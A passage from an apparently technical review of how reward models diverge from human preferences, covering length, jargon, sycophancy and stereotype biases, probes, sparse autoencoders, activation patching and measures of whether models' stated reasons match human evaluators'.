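### Disagreement with recorded choices

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model from the OpenAssistant project with the human choices it had learned from. The data were 160,800 pairs of dialogues published by Anthropic, in which evaluators had picked the more helpful or less harmful dialogue. The model scored the rejected dialogue higher in 26% of the pairs. That is a share of all the pairs, although the paper's abstract could be read as referring only to those where a language model also disagreed with the human choice.

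This figure is 100% minus the model's label accuracy, which was 74%. Many of the recorded choices may be mistakes or close calls, so it doesn't show that the model used different cues from the evaluators. When Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which dialogue in each pair was more helpful or harmless, it found no difference in 73% of them. Where it had a preference, it agreed with the evaluators on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on Anthropic's data, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

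Training also moved the model's preferences in the intended direction. With other features held constant, a harmless dialogue scored 0.85 points below a harmful one before training and 2.09 points above it afterward, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model remained somewhat sensitive to tone. After another language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs, accuracy dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features that Revel and colleagues checked, only positivity of tone had a clear effect, and some changes in tone raised the odds of a new error by 12% or 13%.

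### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and people the same pairs of altered answers. They tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite the result to weaken the feature again. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting tends to alter an answer in unplanned ways and comparing two rewrites helps cancel those changes out.

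Four reward models scored both versions. Three online workers judged each pair, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise in language technology. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

That average covers very different results:

- **Structure:** The models chose the more structured answer about 90% of the time, and so did people. They conflicted on only 12.6% of pairs.
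- **Length:** The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** The models chose the more technical answer 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%.
- **Vagueness:** The models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and conflicted with people on more than half of the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** People chose the more flattering answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. Chat models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it 75–85% of the time.

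Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well the difference in a feature between two answers predicted which one was chosen. Across the five features, the correlation averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but the more important difference is that people, on average, slightly avoided the features the model favoured.

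The 39.4% probably overstates the mismatch because people often disagreed with one another. The paper counts a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, so its 71.9% agreement on length implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of those pairs. Three coin tosses would match 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because people could also call a tie. With votes this noisy, even a model that matched people's preferences exactly would often disagree with the majority. The overall rates are more reliable, but noise pulls them towards 50%, so people may have disliked the longer answers more than 33.7% suggests. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the judges for that feature knew the purpose of the experiment.

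The alterations didn't perfectly isolate one feature either. In the paper's example of added length, the longer version of a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, but also phrases like "cardiovascular system functionality". People who rejected the longer version may have been rejecting the jargon. The models and the people judged the same pairs, so they did respond differently to something, but it may not have been length alone.

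The reward models' taste for jargon may have come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. That is a slight preference, while people in the experiment clearly disliked jargon. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany real knowledge, and the experiment was designed to separate the two. The models' 47.5% is close to the rate in the training data, as if they had learned how often jargon is chosen but not in which cases. But the online workers in the experiment were not the people whose preferences made up the training data, so different tastes could also explain part of the gap.

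To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary pairs. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

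| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered answer | Change in conflict with people | 95% interval for change in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are too large to be explained by chance. The extra examples always penalize the feature, which helps when models favor it more than people do. For structure and sycophancy, the models already chose the altered answer about as often as people did, or less often, so the correction made them choose it too rarely.

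The models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of label accuracy, hardly changed, even though their preferences had changed. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) lists RewardBench scores of up to 95.0%, and *Skill-RM* reaches 85.0% on the harder RewardBench 2. Models with scores like these can still differ considerably in what they respond to.

Developers who try to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer or a wordy one. An older model did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was wordy and sometimes chose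 a shorter wrong answer over it.

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. OpenAI's researchers had suspected the opposite problem with InstructGPT, that labelers rewarded hedging too much.

### The same preference data, different judges

Altered pairs test only the features that a researcher thinks of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by using ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2. Two models from the same developer gave their highest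 scores to "LOVE" and "freedom".

To compare the models with people, the researchers used data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people or ideas, each time picking the one they ranked higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the volunteers, and 0.55 between two models. If there were no ties, a model and the volunteers would order about 65% of pairs the same way, and two models about 78%.

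The volunteers and the models ranked some items very differently. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first out of more than 7,000 items, while its average rank among the models was 320. They ranked "Black people" about 200th, while its average rank among the models was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suspect that the models' low ranking comes from data meant to make chatbots harmless, where the names of such groups appear disproportionately often in rejected answers.

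The volunteers weren't a representative sample or the reward models' own evaluators, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. One-word answers are also unlike most of the text reward models are trained on. So the 0.29 doesn't measure how well the models learned their evaluators' preferences. These problems don't explain the differences between models as easily, because every model was given the same question.

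A later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced part of these differences to the language models on which developers build reward models. The researchers used 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing ever and 27 about the worst. For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training.

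The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared. However, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method preserves more of the original language model.

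Reward models trained on the same preference data therefore don't always make the same judgments. Few comparisons of chatbot answers bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so the pretrained model's biases can determine which one the reward model scores higher. This is another case of underspecification, but the differences are more predictable than those between the copies of BERT, which came from random details of training. A developer's choice of Llama or Gemma partly determines which answers the reward model will score highly.

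### Stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models for social preferences, five of them in depth. In one test, a model scores two continuations of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the continuation that went against the stereotype in 60% of the pairs about religion, 57% of those about race, 42% of those about professions and 36% of those about gender. Its average across all pairs was 49%, so it looks neutral overall. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 showed a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes, and none showed the reverse.

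A second test changes only the pronouns in a sentence. Skywork's model chose the female version over the male one 27% of the time, and another model, Eurus, chose it 65% of the time. A third, ArmoRM, had almost no preference, yet it favoured gender stereotypes more strongly than the other four in the first test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that a preference for male or female wording depends largely on the individual training run, since the models' preferences differed in direction even though their training data partly overlapped. The wording of the instruction also affects the results, and a different instruction raised Skywork's figure from 27% to 39%.

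Reward models with higher RewardBench scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes. Even for race and religion, the link disappeared among reward models built on the same family of language models, so the choice of language model predicted this behaviour better than the RewardBench score did.

InternLM2 avoided stereotypes more than the other four models, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Part of what it had learned was to avoid sentences about certain groups, which someone who looked only at its low rate of stereotyping might mistake for a sense of fairness. This result also depended on the instruction, and with a different one InternLM2 behaved much like the others.

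### Copied, amplified and new biases

People also like long, polished and agreeable answers, so a reward model that scores such answers highly may have learned human preferences correctly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that an analysis of existing preference data found people more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Length can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. When developers suppressed the influence of length in training, reward models failed more than twice as often on prompts where evaluators wanted the longer answer.

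If a reward model has copied a bias from its evaluators, learning their preferences more accurately won't remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if evaluators favour agreement on average, a reward model that fits them perfectly will favour it too. The bias then comes from the evaluators' choices, so developers would have to change the evaluators, their instructions or the questions put to them.

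A bias can also grow without any error in learning. Suppose two answers differ only in length and people choose the longer one 57% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these choices exactly gives the longer answer a lead of log(0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 0.28 points. Its predicted probability matches people's choices, but a developer who always takes the higher-scoring answer will get the longer one every time. A slight taste has become a fixed rule. (Training a chatbot on the scores can exaggerate it in a similar way.)

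This kind of amplification doesn't reverse people's preferences, so it can't explain why the models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* usually chose longer answers when people usually chose shorter ones. The experiments suggest three other sources for biases that evaluators don't share. A model may reward a cue that merely accompanied what evaluators valued, as with jargon. It may inherit biases from its pretrained language model, as with freedom and love. Or it may learn an overcorrection from its developers, as with the penalty on long mathematical answers.

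To show that evaluators don't share a model's bias, researchers need people's reactions to the same altered answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected these reactions, but RM-Bench, Fein and colleagues, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the models against standards of correctness or fairness. People may well share the models' preference for confident wrong answers, in which case the models learned it from them.

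Researchers are also automating the search for features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filtered them using altered answers. The six it kept include preferences for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language, which are more specific than "length" or "polish". A developer could show answers altered in these ways to the evaluators whose choices train the model. None of the experiments described here did that, so they compare reward models with other people or with a standard, and only indirectly with the people the models learned from.

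## What do measurements inside reward models show?

Altering an answer shows what a reward model's score responds to, but not why. In RM-Bench, the wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat scored only 0.01 less than the correct one. The reward model may have failed to detect the error, or its internal activity may have differed clearly between the two answers without affecting the score. Developers would need to fix these problems differently, because the model lacks the information it needs only in the first case. Researchers can investigate which explanation is right because they can record and change every number a neural network computes on the way to its output.

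### Training and testing a probe

By its last layer, a reward model has turned the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, often several thousand, written h. The score is a weighted sum of them:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the answer from the same numbers. To train one for harmlessness, researchers follow four steps:

1. They collect answers that people have labelled harmful or harmless.
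2. They run each answer through the reward model and save h, leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. They fit a new set of weights that predicts the label from h.
4. They measure how often the probe gives the right label for answers left out of its training.

A good result means that h contains information about harm that a simple formula can extract, but the score may not depend on that information. Suppose h has only two numbers. The first is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and the second is the answer's length in hundreds of words. If the score's weights are 0 and 1, a short accurate answer (1, 1) scores 1 and a long inaccurate answer (0, 3) scores 3. A probe with weights 1 and 0 would identify accurate answers every time, although accuracy has no effect on the score.

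Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used probes to build MRMBench, a benchmark that covers six qualities of an answer, with about 9,800 to 14,700 training examples for each and about 1,000 test examples. The probe chooses between two labels in the easy version, such as harmful and harmless, and among three in the hard version, such as harmful, slightly harmful and harmless. The table gives probe accuracy for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had the best average of the models listed, and for a baseline that uses the same language model.

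| Quality | Baseline, easy | GPM, easy | GPM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 63.0% |

The reward model's largest gain over the baseline was on harmlessness. Correctness was much harder to extract, at 51.5% with three labels. No reward model ranked near the top for all six qualities.

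Some of these accuracies may reflect the test more than the models. Another reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, got 54.5% on the easy version of harmlessness and 45.5% on the hard one. These add up to 100%, as they would if 54.5% of the test answers were harmful and the probe labelled every answer harmful in the first test and harmless in the second. On complexity, five different reward models scored exactly 90.9%, which also looks like the result of always choosing the most common label. Wang and colleagues say they balanced the labels, so there may be another explanation. Still, a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison to the accuracy of a probe that ignores h.

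To test whether the benchmark predicts anything useful, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models from two language models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and then used each reward model to train a chatbot. For all six qualities, probe accuracy on the hard version of the benchmark correlated at more than 0.8 with how often the trained chatbot's answers beat the original chatbot's. Probes can therefore help choose between reward models with little compute. The correlation is weaker evidence that the reward models' scores depended on what the probes found, because training on more comparisons could have improved both the probes' accuracy and the scores.

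Wang and colleagues also tried to identify which qualities a particular score relies on. They grouped the saved activity for labelled answers into clusters and measured how far a new answer's h lay from the centre of each. An exchange in which a request for pipe bomb instructions was refused lay close to the harmlessness clusters, and they took this to mean that the score relied more on harmlessness. But closeness only shows that the reward model represented this exchange much as it represented others about harm. In the two-number example, accurate answers would form a tight cluster even though accuracy doesn't affect the score.

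The distances were still useful for filtering training data. When Wang and colleagues discarded examples that were far from every cluster, the chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 57.4% with ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. An answer unlike any in the labelled data may well get an unreliable score, whatever the reward model bases that score on.

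### ArmoRM's labelled scores

Some developers try to design reward models whose scores can be explained. ArmoRM, built on Llama 3, produces 19 separate scores with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, and the weighted sum is the final reward. If the labels are accurate, a developer can see why an answer scored well.

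An informal analysis of ArmoRM first tested whether its 19 scores are independent, using 1,600 answers from Anthropic's preference data. Helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of .94, and complexity and verbosity had one of .77. The average absolute correlation across all pairs of scores was .45. Some overlap is reasonable because correct answers are usually more helpful, but at .94 the helpfulness and correctness scores give a developer nearly the same information. Similarity between the weights that produce two scores accounted for only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. The rest may come from the activity those weights act on, or from the answers themselves.

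The analysis then tested how often each score was higher for the answer people preferred. Only one of the 19 scores reached 65% on 800 pairs from the same data, while 17 did on RewardBench. A score can accurately measure one quality without predicting which answer people prefer. The verbosity score was higher for the preferred answer in 39% of the 800 pairs, which may mean that people preferred the less wordy answer. The helpfulness score was higher in 43%, but Anthropic's data include pairs in which evaluators had to pick the less harmful dialogue, where an unhelpful refusal can be the right choice.

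A better test uses pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data contain human ratings for five of ArmoRM's labels, so pairs could be chosen that differed by at least two points out of four on one quality and by at most one point on the others. The verbosity score was higher for the wordier answer in 95% of pairs, and the complexity score was higher for the more complex answer in 86%, though from only 35 pairs. The helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer in 67%. A developer could reasonably trust the verbosity label, but would have much less reason to trust an explanation based on helpfulness. Even an accurate label describes only what one of the 19 scores measures, not which cues in the answer produced that score.

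### Splitting activity into sparse features

A probe finds only properties that researchers already have labels for, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for structure without labels. These are useful because single neurons are hard to interpret when several properties share them, which is how a neural network can represent more properties than it has neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained on a model's saved activity. Its first half turns the activity z into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild z from that list. In the version that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *SparseRM*, the formulas are:

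f = ReLU(Wₑz + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in rebuilding z, and the second penalizes a large sum of the entries in f, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of f measures the strength of one feature. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity that it adds to the rebuilt ẑ.

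For example, suppose the activity is z = (2.2, 1.6) and the autoencoder has learned the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). It could rebuild z as 2.2 of A plus 1.6 of C, for a total of 3.8. It could also use 1 of A plus 2 of B, since 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, for a total of 3. Both descriptions are exact, so the choice between them depends on the penalty, which is lower for the smaller total. A and B are therefore active and C is not. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name it, for example "refuses a dangerous request".

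According to *SAFER* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to study safety in reward models, researchers had mostly used them to study how models generate text and had paid little attention to reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder's features into the reward model, so that the score is a sum of contributions from separate features and a developer can calculate exactly how much each one added. The features' names are less certain, because a description that correctly predicts when a feature is active may also fit unrelated features, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of this research.

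SparseRM builds a reward model from sparse features. Liu and colleagues ran preferred and rejected answers through a language model, Gemma 2, and used an existing sparse autoencoder to measure how often each feature was active for each kind of answer. They selected the 128 features with the largest difference in favour of preferred answers and the 128 with the largest difference in favour of rejected ones. For each new answer, they measured how far the model's activity pointed in the direction of each selected feature, and they trained a small network to turn these measurements into a score. They trained only 0.13 million weights, compared with 39 to 108 million for the other reward models they tested. The table shows label accuracy on one dataset about truthfulness and two about safety, both with the selected directions and with replacements for them.

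| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Strengths of the sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All the activity | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

SparseRM's accuracy shows that an ordinary language model's activity already contains most of what is needed to predict these preferences. But random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate. Information about people's preferences was evidently spread widely through the activity, so good predictions from the selected features don't show that those features are the reasons for the preferences. Liu and colleagues did find that SparseRM was 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the version using all the activity at filtering data for training a chatbot.

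Activity along a feature's direction is also different from the activity of the feature itself. In the example with A, B and C, feature C is inactive, but the activity along its direction is 1.6 because B points partly the same way. So if C were named "refuses a dangerous request", SparseRM would still pass on a value of 1.6 for an answer that contained no refusal.

### Testing whether a feature affects the score

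Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether it affects the score. Activation patching does this by copying activity from one run of a network into another, as in the tests on XOR networks. Suppose researchers copy part of the activity from a run on the correct answer about Schrödinger's cat into a run on the wrong answer. If the score rises to that of the correct answer, the copied part carried the difference. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activity and measure how much the output changes. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a network, so they need to compare the effect with that of other directions.

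The software library *reward-lens* (2026) adapts such methods to reward models. Most existing tools trace how a language model arrives at its next word, which a reward model doesn't produce. The library instead measures how far each component moves the model's activity along w, the score's weight vector. Its developers tried it on ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model, with about 695 RewardBench pairs for each.

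An intervention can change a model's output without showing how the model normally produces it. The survey of sparse autoencoders warns that a patch can reproduce an output through parts of the network that are disconnected or dormant in normal use. Suppose an internal number a is 1 for accurate answers and 0 for inaccurate ones, but doesn't affect the score. A second number, b, would raise the score, but it is 0 for every ordinary answer. A researcher tests the direction that weights a and b equally, copying the activity along that direction from an accurate answer (1, 0) to an inaccurate one (0, 0). The inaccurate answer becomes (0.5, 0.5), and its score rises because b is no longer 0. Activity along this direction distinguishes accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and changing it changes the score, yet accuracy doesn't affect the score of any unaltered answer. Changing a and b separately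 would show that only b affects the score.

This kind of evidence supports fairly narrow claims. A researcher might establish that a direction carries information about factual errors, and that moving activity along it lowers the score by half a point on a certain set of answers, much more than moving it along random directions does. That would show that the reward model's score is sensitive to something related to errors, but it would not fully describe how the model judges answers. More than one full description might fit the evidence, as the many explanations of tiny XOR networks suggest.

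### Information that models represent but misread

The clearest demonstration that a model can represent a cue but use it wrongly comes from judgments of fact, not preference. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The study extends Brunswik's lens model by splitting the judge's side into two steps. The language model first encodes the cues in its internal activity, then uses that activity to produce an answer. Probes measure the first step, while the answers depend on both.

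One way to score these judgments is to measure how often a random AI text gets a higher rating for being AI-written than a random human text. Guessing gives 50%. The table converts Laubrock's results to this scale, using the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible answers after being trained as assistants.

| Texts | Probes (median) | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen3 8B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
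| Short chat messages | 83% | 28% | 29% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | 52% | 24% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | 68% | 49% |

Figures far below 50% can't come from a general reluctance to answer "AI", because that would lower the ratings of all texts equally. They mean that the models tended to treat signs of AI writing as signs of human writing, and the reverse. (The final one-word answers often hid this, since many models gave the same answer to nearly every text.)

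Laubrock applied the lens model equation to the chat messages, with 34 measurable text properties as cues, to find out which cues the models used. G, which is 1 when a judge weights the cues in the best proportions, was −.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −.61 for Qwen3. These models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as evidence of AI authorship, but the AI messages in this collection contained more verbs and adverbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as stiff and formal. However, G was +.37 for OLMo 2 after it had learned from example answers. G was between .69 and .78 for the probes, which is unsurprising because Laubrock had trained them on the correct answers.

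A simple classifier that counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the information was already on the surface of the texts. The probes therefore didn't reveal any deep understanding of authorship either. The useful cues also varied between kinds of text, and a probe trained on newspaper segments tended to get the chat messages backwards. A judge who relied on the same cues everywhere would do well on one kind of text and badly on another.

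A second task used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Before the six models were trained as assistants, probes could identify the true statements perfectly in all of them. Yet one of the models, Apertus, rated the true statement higher in only about 27% of pairs at that stage. After it had learned from example answers, it got essentially every pair right. Laubrock then patched activity from the trained version into the untrained one. Patching halfway through the network fully corrected the answers when done at the words that follow the statement, but had no effect when done at the statement itself. Training had mainly changed how Apertus used its information about the statement. In OLMo 2, though, patching the statement alone at an earlier layer transferred 82% of the improvement, so training had also changed how that model represented the statement.

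Laubrock also trained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. Its answers then ranked the AI text higher in about 94% of pairs of newspaper segments, but in only about 34% of pairs of chat messages. A probe could still separate human from AI chat messages about as well as before. The model's answers to individual chat messages closely followed a probe trained on news, with a rank correlation of .68. The model had learned cues that work for news and applied them to chat messages, where they often point to the wrong answer.

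If training on human preferences works similarly, a reward model could represent an answer's accuracy and still base its score on length. Laubrock's experiments don't test this, since they used questions with correct answers rather than people's preferences. The models were also fairly small, and the training experiment used only OLMo 2.

A related gap appears when small language models grade solutions to mathematics and science problems. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a large model, DeepSeek-V3, score solutions for qualities such as logic and factual accuracy. Probes trained on the activity of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters predicted these scores much better than the same models did when asked to grade the solutions directly. Since the scores came from DeepSeek-V3, the result shows that the small models contain information about another AI's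 judgments, which may differ from people's.

### The evaluator's side of the comparison

Researchers can't replace a human evaluator's thought that an answer contains a false date and then let the evaluator finish judging it. To compare a model's representations with a person's, they therefore rely on what people say and do. One common method is to ask people how similar things are. If someone considers stealing sweets more similar to stealing a bicycle than to buying sweets, that suggests they sort actions by whether they are theft rather than by the object involved.

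Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give an early example of how this might matter for AI. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate how moral each action was and how similar each pair was. They also obtained similarities from 20 language models, either by comparing the models' internal representations of the descriptions or by asking GPT models for a rating. They measured how human-like a model's representations were by correlating its similarities with people's.

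They then gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program. The program chose among 25 of the actions and learned from the human morality ratings of its choices. It estimated an action's rating from those of similar actions, so a bad rating for stealing sweets would count against stealing a bicycle too. If the model rated stealing sweets as similar to buying sweets, the bad rating would wrongly count against buying them. Finally, the program chose among the remaining 25 actions, which were new to it. Programs with more human-like similarities made better choices in both stages and took fewer immoral actions while learning.

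The same pattern held for most of ten kinds of rating, including fairness and honesty, but not when the program had to predict how difficult unfamiliar actions were. In a test designed to show the pattern's limits, where the reward was the number of letters in the description, human similarities were not the best guide. Wynn and colleagues kept the similarities fixed while the program learned, so differences in performance came from the similarities. But their learning program was far simpler than a reward model, and the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

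Similarity ratings are also judgments, so Hoffman's problem applies to them too. A person may rate two actions as similar because both hurt someone who trusted the offender, while a model may rate them as similar because both descriptions mention money. Their ratings could agree on all 1,225 pairs of 50 actions even if their reasons differed. Later work compares the motives that people and models attribute to others. It collects more than ratings, but it still depends on answers to questions.

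People's explanations don't settle the matter either, as the rheumatologists' stated policies showed. In Laubrock's study, for example, students had named features they thought typical of AI writing, such as dashes and perfect capitalization, but these were of little use for identifying the shortened chat messages. People in a separate experiment could still tell those messages apart fairly well, ranking the AI message higher in about 82% of pairs. They must have relied mostly on other cues, which can't be identified from the students' list.

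## Do reward models that write out their reasons judge for human reasons?

Some preference datasets include evaluators' written explanations of their choices, so researchers can compare those explanations with the assessments that generative reward models write. In the French Revolution example, the evaluator and the model gave different reasons for the same choice.

Wang and colleagues, who gave that example in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also measured how often correct verdicts come with poor reasons. They tested models on HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons that people explained in writing, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check each model's critique against the human one. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% of those from a specialised reward model with 7 billion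 parameters. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

These percentages measure spurious correctness, the share of a model's correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match the reference reasons. Their accuracy depends on how reliably those matches are judged. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. Gemini got 45 or 46 right using the best methods of comparing them with human critiques, but only 36 when it judged them directly.

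### Measuring agreement on reasons

A different team, Wang and colleagues in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a more detailed measure called rationale consistency. It is the average share of the evaluators' points that a model recovers in its own list of reasons. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the evaluators' explanation of each choice into separate points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates.
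2. The model under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model pairs the two lists one to one and scores each pair from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match).
4. The researchers add up the scores for each comparison, divide by the number of human points, and average the results.

One-to-one pairing prevents a model from earning credit more than once for a single broad remark, and the fixed length prevents it from listing every possible point. The test used 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, with an average of 4.4 human points each.

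In one of them, a user asked for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offered slogans with hashtags. Answer B offered three ads under a heading that described them as fewer than 100 characters. The evaluators preferred B, as did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. The table shows which of the evaluators' points each model also made.

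| Evaluators' point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Yes | No |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Yes | No |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Yes | No |
| Rationale consistency | 75% | 0% |

o3-mini gave as its reasons that B described its ads as under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled each option. It didn't mention the actual length of any ad. A's first slogan has 119 characters with its two hashtags, so A did break the 100-character limit. But a judge that trusted B's heading would have given B the same credit even if B's ads had been too long.

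The last point in the table is a fault in B, the answer that the evaluators preferred. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a model's written reasons cover the points that people raised, including those against the answer they preferred.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in 2025. Models with higher label accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate over the whole test, yet o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. The best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, though newer ones may do better.

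A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without knowing what a person would score. In one comparison, a user insisted that a minister had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Three evaluators preferred the same answer, and GPT-5 pooled their comments into three points. One evaluator had objected only that the other answer made an unsupported claim about what the politician Geoffrey Howe said. That evaluator would have matched one of the three points on the pooled list.

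The measure ranks models reliably. Using DeepSeek-R1 instead of a Qwen3 model to match the lists barely changed the scores. On 207 creative-writing comparisons explained by different people, the ranking of models correlated at .85 with the original ranking.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually means that a system behaves well during training to hide different goals, and their results contain no evidence that the models hide goals.

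### Training on verdicts alone

The same researchers trained generative reward models from two Qwen3 models, using either the usual reward for correct verdicts alone or that reward multiplied by a rationale reward. With the combined reward, a model received nothing for a wrong verdict and little for a correct verdict with reasons unlike the evaluators'.

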